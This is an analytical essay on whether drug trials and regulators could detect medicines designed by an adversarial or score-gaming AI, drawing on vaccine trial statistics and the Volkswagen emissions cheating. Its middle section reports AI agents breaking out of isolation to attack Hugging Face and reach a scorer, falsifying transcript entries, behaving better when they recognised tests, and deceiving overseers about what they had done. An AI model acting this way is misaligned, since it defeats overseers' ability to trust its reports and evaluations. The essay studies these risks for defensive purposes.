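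The FDA should probably still go ahead, because honest errors are common and nobody has yet seen an adversarial designer. It also expects sponsors to combine several kinds of evidence rather than rely on one model. But a model that predicts human reactions better than an animal study does isn't necessarily a better defence against someone who can query it a million times. This is a reason to keep at least one test on living material for each important kind of harm, even after computer models become more accurate on average.

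## What a clinical trial proves about a product designed to pass it

In a clinical trial, investigators usually give a product to some people, withhold it from others and record what happens to both groups. If the people who got a vaccine fall ill more often than those who didn't, the vaccine is probably to blame, even if nobody can explain why. A trial can therefore reveal a harm that nobody thought of, whereas a toxicologist needs some idea of which harms to look for. This probably makes the trial the hardest step in drug review for an adversarial designer to defeat, provided that the clinics report real data. But a trial covers fewer people and a shorter period than the use that follows, which limits what a clean result can prove.

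### Four safeguards against bias

A randomised trial assigns the product by chance. If volunteers or their doctors could choose, the two groups might differ in age, health or caution, and those differences could hide a harm or look like one. Random assignment tends to balance such traits between the groups, including traits nobody has measured. This removes the selection bias that makes it hard to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people once a vaccine is on sale.

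Randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start. People who know they got a new vaccine may pay more attention to their headaches, and a doctor who knows may order more tests. Blinding removes this bias by not telling participants whether they got the vaccine or the placebo. In a double-blind trial, the staff don't know either. Blinding matters a lot for headaches and tiredness and much less for deaths.

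Another bias can enter during the analysis. An investigator who compares two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a fluke, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" of a product that does nothing. Choosing the endpoint in advance prevents this. Safety data should stay open-ended, though, because a fixed list covers only the harms somebody expected. Vaccine trials therefore also record unsolicited adverse events, meaning any medical problem a volunteer reports, whether or not the vaccine caused it.

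Larger trials often have an independent safety board, which looks at the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Without a board, a sponsor that had spent years and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on the product would have to decide whether a cluster of illnesses was bad luck. The board removes that conflict of interest and lets everyone else stay blinded.

These safeguards mainly stop honest people from fooling themselves, but they also work well against an adversarial designer, because a designer that has finished its product cannot influence which volunteers get it.

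### Why a trial is hard to deceive

Unlike a laboratory test against the specification, a randomised trial doesn't rely on the designer's account of the product. An error or a lie in that account doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups.

The designer also has to predict how people will react, and a trial records many reactions at once. If the designer predicts each of 100 outcomes with 99% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of being right about all of them. It can't rehearse cheaply either, because that would mean running trials of its own. (Whether an AI system could predict human reactions well enough to exploit a gap in a trial is a separate question.)

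A large trial can rule out the worst outcomes almost completely. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine that seriously injures one in 100 within a month, the trial should produce about 150 injuries, and the chance of seeing none is effectively zero. A designer who wants a harmful product to pass an honest trial of that size is therefore limited to harms that are rare, that appear late, that affect people who did not take part or that its measurements do not detect.

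### An AI-designed vaccine in 39 volunteers

In June 2026 the *Journal of Infection* published the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, a vaccine from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax. Its developers used machine learning to design the antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. They wanted one antigen to work against all sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 and many bat viruses. Nobody has suggested that the vaccine is harmful, but the trial shows how much a small early study can establish about a computer-generated design.

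According to the trial's protocol, University Hospital Southampton NHS Foundation Trust's *Phase I Vaccine Study of pEVAC-PS* (2021), the team generated libraries of candidate antigens by computer and then narrowed them down through laboratory screening and animal tests. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) says this is the first time a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations has been tested in people, a description that leaves out the screening and animal tests.

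The trial enrolled 39 healthy adults aged 18 to 50 who had already had a COVID-19 vaccine. They received two doses of pEVAC-PS 28 days apart, at one of four strengths from 0.2 to 1.2 milligrams. The trial had no placebo group or blinding, and the investigators did not assign the strengths at random. Lutton (2026), in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*, reports that they enrolled the groups in sequence and tried each higher strength only after checking the safety of the one before. Small trials can have stronger designs. *Safety, Tolerability, and Immunogenicity of a DNA Vaccine (pGX9501) Against SARS-CoV-2* describes a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled phase 1 trial of another DNA vaccine.

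The Southampton protocol focused on protecting the volunteers. In each group, one person would receive the vaccine first, and staff would watch that person for an hour and telephone the next day before vaccinating anyone else. A similar delay would probably have spared five of the six volunteers in the TGN1412 trial. A single serious event that the vaccine might have caused would stop all further doses until a local safety committee had reviewed it, and the team would need the regulator's permission to restart. The committee's chairman and the chief investigator both worked at the University of Southampton. A committee with this link is probably adequate for a trial of 39 volunteers, but a trial of thousands would need a more independent board.

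The volunteers kept diaries of expected symptoms for seven days after each dose and of any other problems for 28 days. Staff collected reports of serious events throughout the trial, which followed people for six to 12 months. Readers can also see changes to the plan in the public register's entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*. In the original protocol, the later groups depended on the immune results from the first six volunteers. The revised version had four groups of nine and relaxed a rule against past infection, presumably because few people in Britain had avoided the virus by then. Changes like these are reasonable during a pandemic.

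No volunteer had a serious adverse event. The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial* reports 121 unsolicited events, all mild or moderate, 23 of which the investigators judged at least possibly related to the vaccine. One volunteer in the lowest-dose group accounted for all seven severe symptoms in the trial. The researchers attributed them to COVID-19, which that person caught within a week of vaccination. They are probably right, but they had to rely on judgement because there was no placebo group to show how often such symptoms occur without the vaccine.

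People judging what caused an event tend to favour familiar explanations. On the protocol's scale, an event counts as "definitely" caused by the vaccine only if it fits a pattern already seen with other vaccines. This rule is sensible when the product resembles earlier vaccines, but a new kind of reaction could never get that rating. The protocol reduces this problem by stopping the trial for any serious event that is possibly linked to the vaccine.

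The immune results were weaker than the safety results. The Brighter Side of News reports modest antibody levels that did not clearly rise with the dose. Antibodies that block infection increased significantly against one Omicron variant in the 0.8 milligram group and against Delta in the 1.2 milligram group, but not against the original SARS virus. Samples from six volunteers contained antibodies that bound to features sarbecoviruses share, as the designers had hoped. Foster explains in *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines* that the results are difficult to interpret because recruitment ran from December 2021 to September 2023, through several waves of infection and booster campaigns, so the volunteers started with very different levels of immunity.

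The paper's claims are narrow. The news aggregator Feedbagel quotes its conclusion that the vaccine was safe and well tolerated and that the results support "the feasibility of this antigen design strategy". According to pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*, the researchers say the vaccine has not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity". They do not claim that it prevents disease, which the trial did not test.

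The University of Southampton's announcement goes further and says that the trial "proves the effectiveness" of a new way of designing vaccines, a claim the results do not support. According to The First Cohort, an unsigned commentary, the paper discloses that several of its authors work for DIOSynVax or own shares in it. The researchers plan a larger phase 2 trial. In August, however, Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026) named an influenza vaccine as the company's next priority, with manufacturing and trials dependent on funding.

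### What zero cases can prove

A trial with no serious reactions doesn't show that the risk is zero. If a vaccine causes a reaction in a proportion p of people, each person has a 1 − p chance of avoiding it, and the chance that n people all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the p that makes this chance 5%.

Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

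| People vaccinated, with no cases | Upper 95% bound on the risk | Cases that the bound allows among 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | about 7.5% | about 7.5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

The Cambridge result is therefore compatible with a serious reaction in about one person in 13. For one dose group of nine people, the exact upper bound is 28%. No expert would expect risks that high from a vaccine of this kind, but that expectation is based on experience with other vaccines and on animal tests, and an adversarial designer could have made the vaccine so that either is a poor guide to its risks.

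The larger figures in the table are for people who receive the vaccine. If half of a 30,000-person trial gets a placebo, the bound doubles to one in 5,000. The rule also works best for reactions that hardly ever occur without the vaccine. If 1% of people would develop an illness anyway during the trial, investigators would expect 150 cases in each group of 15,000. The vaccinated group would need about 36 more cases than the placebo group, or one for every 420 or so people vaccinated, before the difference was statistically significant.

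*Safety and Immunogenicity of SW-BIC-213, a Modified COVID-19 Lipo-Polyplex mRNA Vaccine* reports a trial in Laos that illustrates how the number of participants affects the chance of seeing an uncommon reaction. None of the 41 people in the first phase had a severe reaction. In the second phase, about 384 of the 480 participants were due to receive the vaccine, and some participants had severe but brief fevers. A reaction that affects one person in 100 has about a 34% chance of occurring at least once among 41 people and a 98% chance among 384.

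Much larger trials have missed rarer harms. American regulators licensed a rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in 1998 after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. At that rate, only about one extra case would be expected in the trials. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

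The rule of three has an advantage over a miss rate when the designer is hostile, because its 95% bound depends on which people take part, not on which products are tested. Whatever risk above one in 10,000 the designer picks, there is at least a 95% chance that a case will be observed in a trial of 30,000 vaccinated people, as long as the participants resemble the people who will use the product and the harm appears during follow-up. A designer that submitted 20 such products could still expect up to one of them to complete its trial without a case.

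### Follow-up and missing participants

Enrolling more people can't make up for a short trial. Following 30,000 people for six months produces 15,000 person-years of data, the same as following 1,500 people for ten years. The two are equally informative only if the risk stays constant over time. If a harm takes two years to appear, the six-month trial will find no cases however many people it enrols.

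Late side effects are not much of a worry for most vaccines, since doctors have generally found that side effects appear within weeks or months. But that experience comes from products whose designers wanted them to be safe, so it is good evidence about accidental harm but much weaker evidence about deliberate harm.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of people in the trial. ISRCTN lists pregnancy, immune deficiency, most autoimmune conditions and a history of severe allergic reactions among the reasons for exclusion from the Cambridge trial, which also excluded children and people over 50. Investigators usually have good reasons to start with healthy adults, who are less likely to suffer badly if something goes wrong. A later trial can include more people and still provide little evidence about a small group. If a group makes up 2% of 30,000 vaccinated participants, it has 600 members,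 and a clean result leaves an upper bound of one in 200 for them.

Finally, a trial's results include only what someone records. The Cambridge investigators planned routine blood tests on four days, the last 42 days after the first dose. More tests over a longer period would find more problems, but would also produce more false alarms to investigate.

### How much a pass should reassure a regulator

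The same trial result can mean different things under different threat models. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate vaccines, or 2%, are harmful. If the faults are accidental and a trial catches 90% of them, it stops 180 harmful vaccines and lets 20 through. If all 9,800 safe candidates also pass, a vaccine that passes has a 20 in 9,820 chance of being harmful, which is about 0.2%, or a tenth of the risk before the trial.

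Now suppose a designer has put the harm in all 200 harmful vaccines where the trial has only a 5% chance of catching it. The trial stops ten and lets 190 through, so a vaccine that passes has a 190 in 9,990 chance of being harmful, or about 1.9%, which is only slightly below the 2% chance before the trial.

Trial size alone could explain such a difference in detection. Among 15,000 vaccinated people, a reaction that affects one in 6,500 has a 90% chance of occurring at least once, while one that affects one in 300,000 has about a 5% chance. If 300 million people were vaccinated, the rarer reaction would injure about 1,000 of them and the more common one about 46,000. A designer who relies only on rarity to hide a harm therefore gives up most of its effect. Harms that appear late, or that affect people outside the trial, don't have this limit.

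A regulator will rarely know which kind of fault it faces. If 190 of the 200 harmful candidates have accidental faults and ten have chosen ones, about 19 with accidental faults and nine or ten with chosen faults will pass the trial. The overall risk after a pass is about 0.3%, but chosen faults have gone from one in 20 of the harmful candidates to a third of the harmful candidates that pass. Further trials of the same design would increase their share.

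Passing a trial can even raise the probability that a vaccine is harmful. Many honest candidates fail because they don't work, but an adversarial designer has a strong reason to make its vaccine effective. If half of the safe candidates fail for this reason and none of the 200 with chosen faults do, 190 harmful vaccines pass alongside 4,900 safe ones. The risk after a pass is then 3.7%, nearly twice what it was before the trial. All of these percentages are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how common chosen faults would be. If they occur in one candidate in a million instead of one in 50, the risk after a pass is very small under any of these assumptions.

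### Releasing a vaccine in stages

Continuing the trial after approval can fill some of the gaps. A health service could offer a vaccine to a randomly chosen part of the population and ask the rest to wait. The people who wait act as a comparison group, like a placebo group except that everyone knows who has had the vaccine.

The Gambia did something like this with hepatitis B vaccine in the 1980s. It introduced the vaccine area by area, in random order, over about four years. Children born before the vaccine reached their area did not receive it, so researchers could compare rates of liver cancer decades later.

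Staged release can detect much rarer harms than a trial. Suppose ten million people are eligible for the vaccine, one million get it at once and the other nine million wait six months. Over that time, a fatal illness normally affects one person in 10,000, and the vaccine adds one case for every 20,000 people who get it. Among 15,000 vaccinated people in a trial, there would be about two cases instead of the normal one or two, and nobody would notice the difference. Among a million, there would be about 150 cases instead of the 100 predicted from the waiting group's rate, a difference too large to blame on chance. The release could also include older people, pregnant women and others whom the trials left out. If the vaccine turned out to be dangerous, nine million people would have avoided it.

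The people who wait also go without protection. If the disease kills one unvaccinated person in 10,000 each month and the vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths, the delay causes about 4,900 deaths. If all nine million people were vaccinated at once, a vaccine with the fault would kill about 450 of them. If the chance of the fault is 1.9%, waiting saves about nine lives on average, so waiting would be a terrible policy in that emergency. If the disease instead kills one unvaccinated person in ten million each month, the same delay causes about five deaths and may be worthwhile.

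Investigators faced this choice in Guinea in 2015, when they tested an Ebola vaccine on the contacts of new patients. They randomly assigned some groups of contacts to immediate vaccination and others to a 21-day delay. Once an interim analysis suggested that the vaccine worked very well, they offered it to everyone immediately.

A health service can get much of the information with fewer deaths from delay by deferring fewer people. If only 500,000 of the ten million waited, about 270 people would die because of the delay in the emergency example, and the waiting group would still be large enough to reveal the extra deaths among the vaccinated. However, 9.5 million people would by then have had the vaccine. Limiting the number of people exposed to a harm requires deferring a large group.

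Neither arrangement can reveal a harm that appears after the deferred group has been offered the vaccine, unless some people never receive it, as in the Gambia. To look for a harm that takes two years to appear, a health service would have to make some people wait two years. Few would agree to that during an epidemic, and it would be hard to justify asking them without evidence of a danger.

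## Whether an AI system could be an adversarial designer

Precautions such as staged release are expensive and sometimes lead to deaths, so it matters how likely an adversarial designer is. To be one, an AI system would need an aim that led it to hide a harm in a medicine, and enough knowledge of the human body to do it. Researchers have a fair amount of direct evidence about how AI systems behave, but it is harder to judge whether any of them could predict a medicine's effects well enough to hide a harm.

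### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, read the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

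OpenAI had asked each agent to break into a target program in a particular way. The test's creators estimated that this was impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets, so an agent with one of those could pass only by fooling the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They had another AI system classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 had written about getting access to the scorer or information about it. It judged this to be the main motive of about 60 agents, and judged that about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts.

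The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, though none of this suggests a wish to injure anyone. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Ethical doubts occasionally restrained them, as when one agent vetoed another's plan to email a real researcher for access to data. None of them seems to have tried to alert a human, which is discouraging for a regulator that depends on whistleblowers. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples the investigators found were all small trials of falsification, but they show why a company shouldn't rely on a record that the AI system could change.

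The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Better behaviour during tests

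A company could test an AI system's conduct before letting it design medicines, but some systems behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The paper compares an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that aimed at greater capability and included no safety training. The early version wrote about being tested in 2.0% of samples, and the late version did so in 20.6%. These figures count only awareness that the model put into words, so the true figures could be higher.

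In a separate experiment, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for instance by lying or sabotaging work. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But they found that reasoning about being tested made o3 less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from o3 recognising the tests.

How much misbehaviour a tester sees depends on how often the system recognises a test. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in 7.9% of all tests, which is close to the true 10%, but if it recognises 99%, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 0.1%.

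Apollo and OpenAI also gave another model, o4-mini, a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same safety training. The training largely suppressed the sabotage, though further probing uncovered some cases. Nobody had trained the model to resist correction, as a determined adversary might. Without a planted goal, the models showed no sign of pursuing long-term misaligned aims, and most of their covert behaviour was a reaction to their immediate situation. An adversarial designer would presumably need a more lasting aim, because a medicine takes years to reach patients. However, the design itself might take only days, and the company would then do the remaining work of bringing the medicine to patients.

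These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Apollo Research announced a further paper, which found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their commercial models makes those models more inclined to seek whatever the grader rewards. In September OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on the trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily.

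It is encouraging that the tests caught these faults. A clean result would have proved less, much as a clinical trial with no injuries doesn't prove a vaccine safe. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that, for the model it did release, observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

Developers don't think their current systems are likely to cause a disaster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had raised the rating from "very low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Some of those models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued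 goals beyond their assigned tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The smaller incidents listed in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had minimal effects.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from use by others, such as a drug company, than from use inside Anthropic. But it considers the risk from outside use only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model is misaligned in ways Anthropic already knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

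Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The commentator thezvi, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

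This is reasonable evidence that a hostile designer is improbable today, but it doesn't give a regulator a probability. A risk that seems low for one system could also add up if thousands of companies used that system to design products.

There seems to be no public case of an AI system sabotaging a medical product. The closest case is a software dispute from November 2026, when several developers claimed that Claude had secretly sabotaged their work, which Anthropic denies. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the most detailed account, from the founder of a matchmaking company. He says that Claude's agents deleted some members' stated preferences about appearance, against instructions, and then reported that they had fixed real problems. His evidence is weak because he had asked a rival company's model to look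 for sabotage. Even on his account, one agent applied a rule about protected traits where it didn't apply and others copied it, which looks more like a mistake than deliberate sabotage.

There is no known case of an AI system deliberately designing a harmful medicine, but this is only mildly reassuring. Few AI-designed medicines have reached patients, and investigators would probably mistake deliberate harm for an ordinary side effect.

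### A designer that only wants to pass

The best-documented misconduct by AI systems is pursuing a good score by improper means. An AI system that designed medicines this way would aim to pass review whether or not its products were safe. It would not be an adversarial designer, because it would not aim to cause harm.

Such a system would be more dangerous when good products are harder to find. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is harmful but passes every test, and the system submits the first candidate that passes. If one in 100 candidates is safe and passes, about 0.1% of submissions will be harmful. If the disease is so hard to treat that only one candidate in a million is safe and passes, about 91% will be. The Hugging Face agents, too, usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task. A company should therefore be most suspicious when an AI system quickly solves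 a problem that no one else has solved, even though that is when the company will most want to believe the result.

Additional tests work better against indifference than against malice. In the difficult example, another independent test with a 10% miss rate would cut the harmful share of an indifferent designer's approved products from 91% to 50%, if safe products still passed. An adversarial designer would reject the safe products and keep searching for a harmful one that passed. An indifferent designer would have no reason to prefer the worst harms, so many of its failures would probably be mild.

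### The argument from failed drugs

The best reason to doubt that an AI system could deliberately hide a harm in a medicine is that a drug's effects in people are hard to predict. Most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, most often because they don't work well enough, even though companies spend years choosing the most promising candidates and stand to earn billions if they choose well. If honest designers can't predict a benefit that they want and can measure, it seems unlikely that anyone could predict a harm that stays hidden until after approval.

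An adversarial designer's task is in some ways harder than an honest designer's. Its product has to work, or nobody will approve it. The product also has to cause a harm that doesn't show up in the trials. If the designer has a 10% chance of achieving the benefit and, when it does, a 10% chance of achieving the hidden harm, only one attempt in 100 will succeed.

Delayed effects are even harder to predict. People and AI systems both learn to predict from past results, but most trials follow patients for months or a few years. For a new kind of product, there may be no records of what happens after ten years. Rare harms are also hard to predict, because a trial with too few cases for the regulator to detect the harm also has too few for the designer to check its prediction.

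### How well models predict effects in people

AI systems have become very good at some parts of biology. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the structure of a key viral protein was published six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee that advises the US government, estimates that AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. Computational design can also produce a successful medicine. The committee cites SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine and the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a phase 3 trial.

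But a protein's structure doesn't reveal everything it will do in a person. The committee notes that it is difficult to infer the function of a novel design without knowing its intended use. It thinks future models may predict more of a biological agent's properties, but only with larger and better datasets. The Cambridge vaccine, whose antigen was designed by computer, produced only modest antibody levels in its first trial.

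An early count of drugs discovered with AI, published in 2024, shows a similar pattern. About 80 to 90% passed phase 1, the early safety stage, compared with perhaps half to two-thirds of drugs in general. Only about 40% passed phase 2, roughly the usual rate. The numbers were small, and companies may have started with easier targets. Still, the count suggests that AI has helped designers avoid early safety problems more than it has helped them predict benefit. This is slightly uncomfortable, because an adversarial designer also needs a product with no early safety problems.

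Newer tests have found large gaps in more basic predictions. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three leading tools on 13 pairs of viral and human proteins known to interact. The tools missed four, five and six of the pairs, although their training data included many of the 13. They also missed the interactions of all four altered versions of one protein, which laboratory measurements had confirmed. Their confidence did not distinguish changes that strengthened the interaction from changes that weakened it. Every pair tested does interact, so the results don't show how often the tools predict interactions that don't exist. But a designer that relied on these tools would often be wrong about what its product did.

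General-purpose AI systems have weaknesses too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. The company found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor changes to existing work. No team's report in this series of exercises has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. However, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Claude Opus 5.5, released about two months earlier. The models may be improving quickly at research even though their judgement is still poor.

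### What the failures don't rule out

Harm may be easier to produce than benefit. A useful drug has to reach the right place, have the right effect and avoid disturbing much else, whereas a single disturbance can be enough to injure someone. Many drugs fail because they turn out to be toxic, even though nobody designed them to be.

Trials reveal most of those failures, however, and an adversarial designer needs a harm that trials miss. Approved drugs are a better guide to how common such harms are. Of the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later received a new boxed warning, prompted a safety communication or left the market for safety reasons. So harms that trials miss are fairly common even when nobody is trying to create them. But only three of the drugs left the market, which suggests that severe hidden harms are much rarer. Producing one on purpose could be as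 difficult as producing a cure.

An adversarial designer doesn't need every attempt to succeed. A company whose products worked one time in 100 might go bankrupt, but an AI system used by many companies could work on 200 products at their expense. If each product had a 1% chance of reaching patients with a hidden harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the system relied on a mistaken theory of how the body works, all 200 could fail for the same reason.

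The system could also learn from its attempts. If it received trial results from hundreds of companies, it would have more evidence than any single company has now, and better predictions would make it much easier to find designs that pass known tests. But a designer learns from trials mainly about the outcomes they measure. The system would get better at predicting efficacy and common, early side effects, and so at passing trials, before it got better at predicting rare or late harms. It could learn about those only from many years of use by large populations, unless it copied a harm already known from an older product. In that case, regulators could study the same evidence and add a test for the harm.

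On this evidence, current AI systems probably couldn't plan a severe, delayed harm. It is easier to imagine a system getting a harmful product through review by luck, or because it doesn't care whether the product is harmful. The answer could change if companies started collecting long-term health data on a large scale and training design systems on it, which they have good medical reasons to do.

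### Why nobody can prove a medicine safe on paper

The ignorance that hinders a designer also hinders anyone who wants to check the design without testing it. Software engineers can sometimes check a program with a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input. They have done this for the core of an operating system, which has too many possible states to test them all. Such a proof is possible because people wrote the rules of the programming language and can state them exactly.

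Nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. A biologist could write a simplified model of the body and prove that a vaccine is harmless in that model. If the model left out a reaction that occurs in real people, the proof would be valid but the vaccine could still be dangerous. The biologist would also have to define harm precisely enough for a proof, across every age, illness and combination of medicines, and over a lifetime.

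Even a very accurate prediction tool would miss some of a product's effects. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. If a tool judged whether a product affects the protein from each gene and was right 99.9% of the time, it would still make about 20 mistakes per product. A laboratory could investigate the false alarms, but the missed effects would go unnoticed.

Combining several tools helps less than it would if their errors were independent. At the miss rates that Feldman and Feldman found, three independent tools would on average all miss fewer than one of the 13 interactions, but the actual tools all missed the same three interactions. This may be partly because the tools are related. One is a modified version of another, and the third uses structures that one of them predicted. This is a common-cause failure, in which checks fail together because they share a source, a method or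 a blind spot, and it matters for reviewers who use AI themselves.

Feldman and Feldman conclude that only experiments can give definitive assurance of safety, and worry that laboratories could never test more than a tiny fraction of what AI systems can design. Limited laboratory capacity is a less serious problem for medicines, because a regulator has to examine only the products that sponsors submit, and the FDA approves only about 50 new drugs in a typical year. But even experiments can't give definitive assurance, since a large trial with no injuries can still miss a rare harm.

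Formal proof can still help with the computer programs used to make and test a medicine. Engineers could prove that the software on a filling line never exceeds the set dose, or that a trial's analysis program calculates what the protocol specifies. Because these programs follow exact rules, reviewers could answer such questions by proof and keep their laboratory time for the medicine itself.

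## How to arrange checks when cheating is expected

Nobody can prove a medicine safe on paper, so a regulator that suspects an adversarial designer has to rely on tests, inspections and limits on how many people a product reaches. Drug regulators have little experience of arranging these to guard against deliberate cheating, but people in other fields have more. American car regulators learned from a scandal, nuclear inspectors and casino regulators assume that somebody may cheat, and programmers have found a way to check a tool whose maker may have meant to deceive them.

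### Cars that recognised the test

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car's exhaust meets legal limits. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The manufacturer does most of this testing and the EPA repeats some of it, much as in drug review.

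From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. It checked the speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other signs, as Daly and Krisher (2015) report in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*. The EPA wrote in its violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at 11 million.

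Volkswagen's cars with defeat devices are probably the closest real parallel to an adversarial designer's product, because the laboratory measurements were accurate and more of the same kind would not have helped. Manufacturers also had to test cars that customers already owned, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year. Yacobucci (2015) notes in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither programme found a problem. This was a common-cause failure, since the checks relied on the same standard test schedules.

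Testing the cars under different conditions exposed the cheating. *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, one of them for nearly 4,000 kilometres. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, showed that a diesel could meet the limit. The test was very inexpensive for one that exposed one of the largest frauds in the car industry. The project award was about $69,387, according to the university team's slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

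Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the measurements in May 2014, and the company blamed a software fault and recalled the cars, which didn't reduce emissions much. It admitted cheating in September 2015, only after the EPA and California had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transportation office, later told European lawmakers that a regulator needs both tests of vehicles in use and the authority to act on the results (Fortune, 2016).

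The EPA then added tests that it does not describe to manufacturers. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," Grundler said, according to Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. They include variations on the standard schedules and measurements on the road. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concludes that the new tests work and that they have detected violations by other manufacturers. The tests also strained a compliance staff that had not grown since 2012, although the number of applications had. The same audit reports that outside experts had expected reputational damage and American penalties to deter this kind of fraud, and that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded the Volkswagens' unusual emissions before the university did, although nobody noticed until later.

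A regulator can also lose the argument over an unexpected test result. British and German ministries found high emissions in their own road tests of other cars. Manufacturers replied that the weather had been too cold, at 10 to 17°C, and that the emission controls had to be reduced to protect the engine. Both ministries accepted this to some degree, according to ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU*, which calls the claim technically dubious.

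### Accounts, seals and surprise visits

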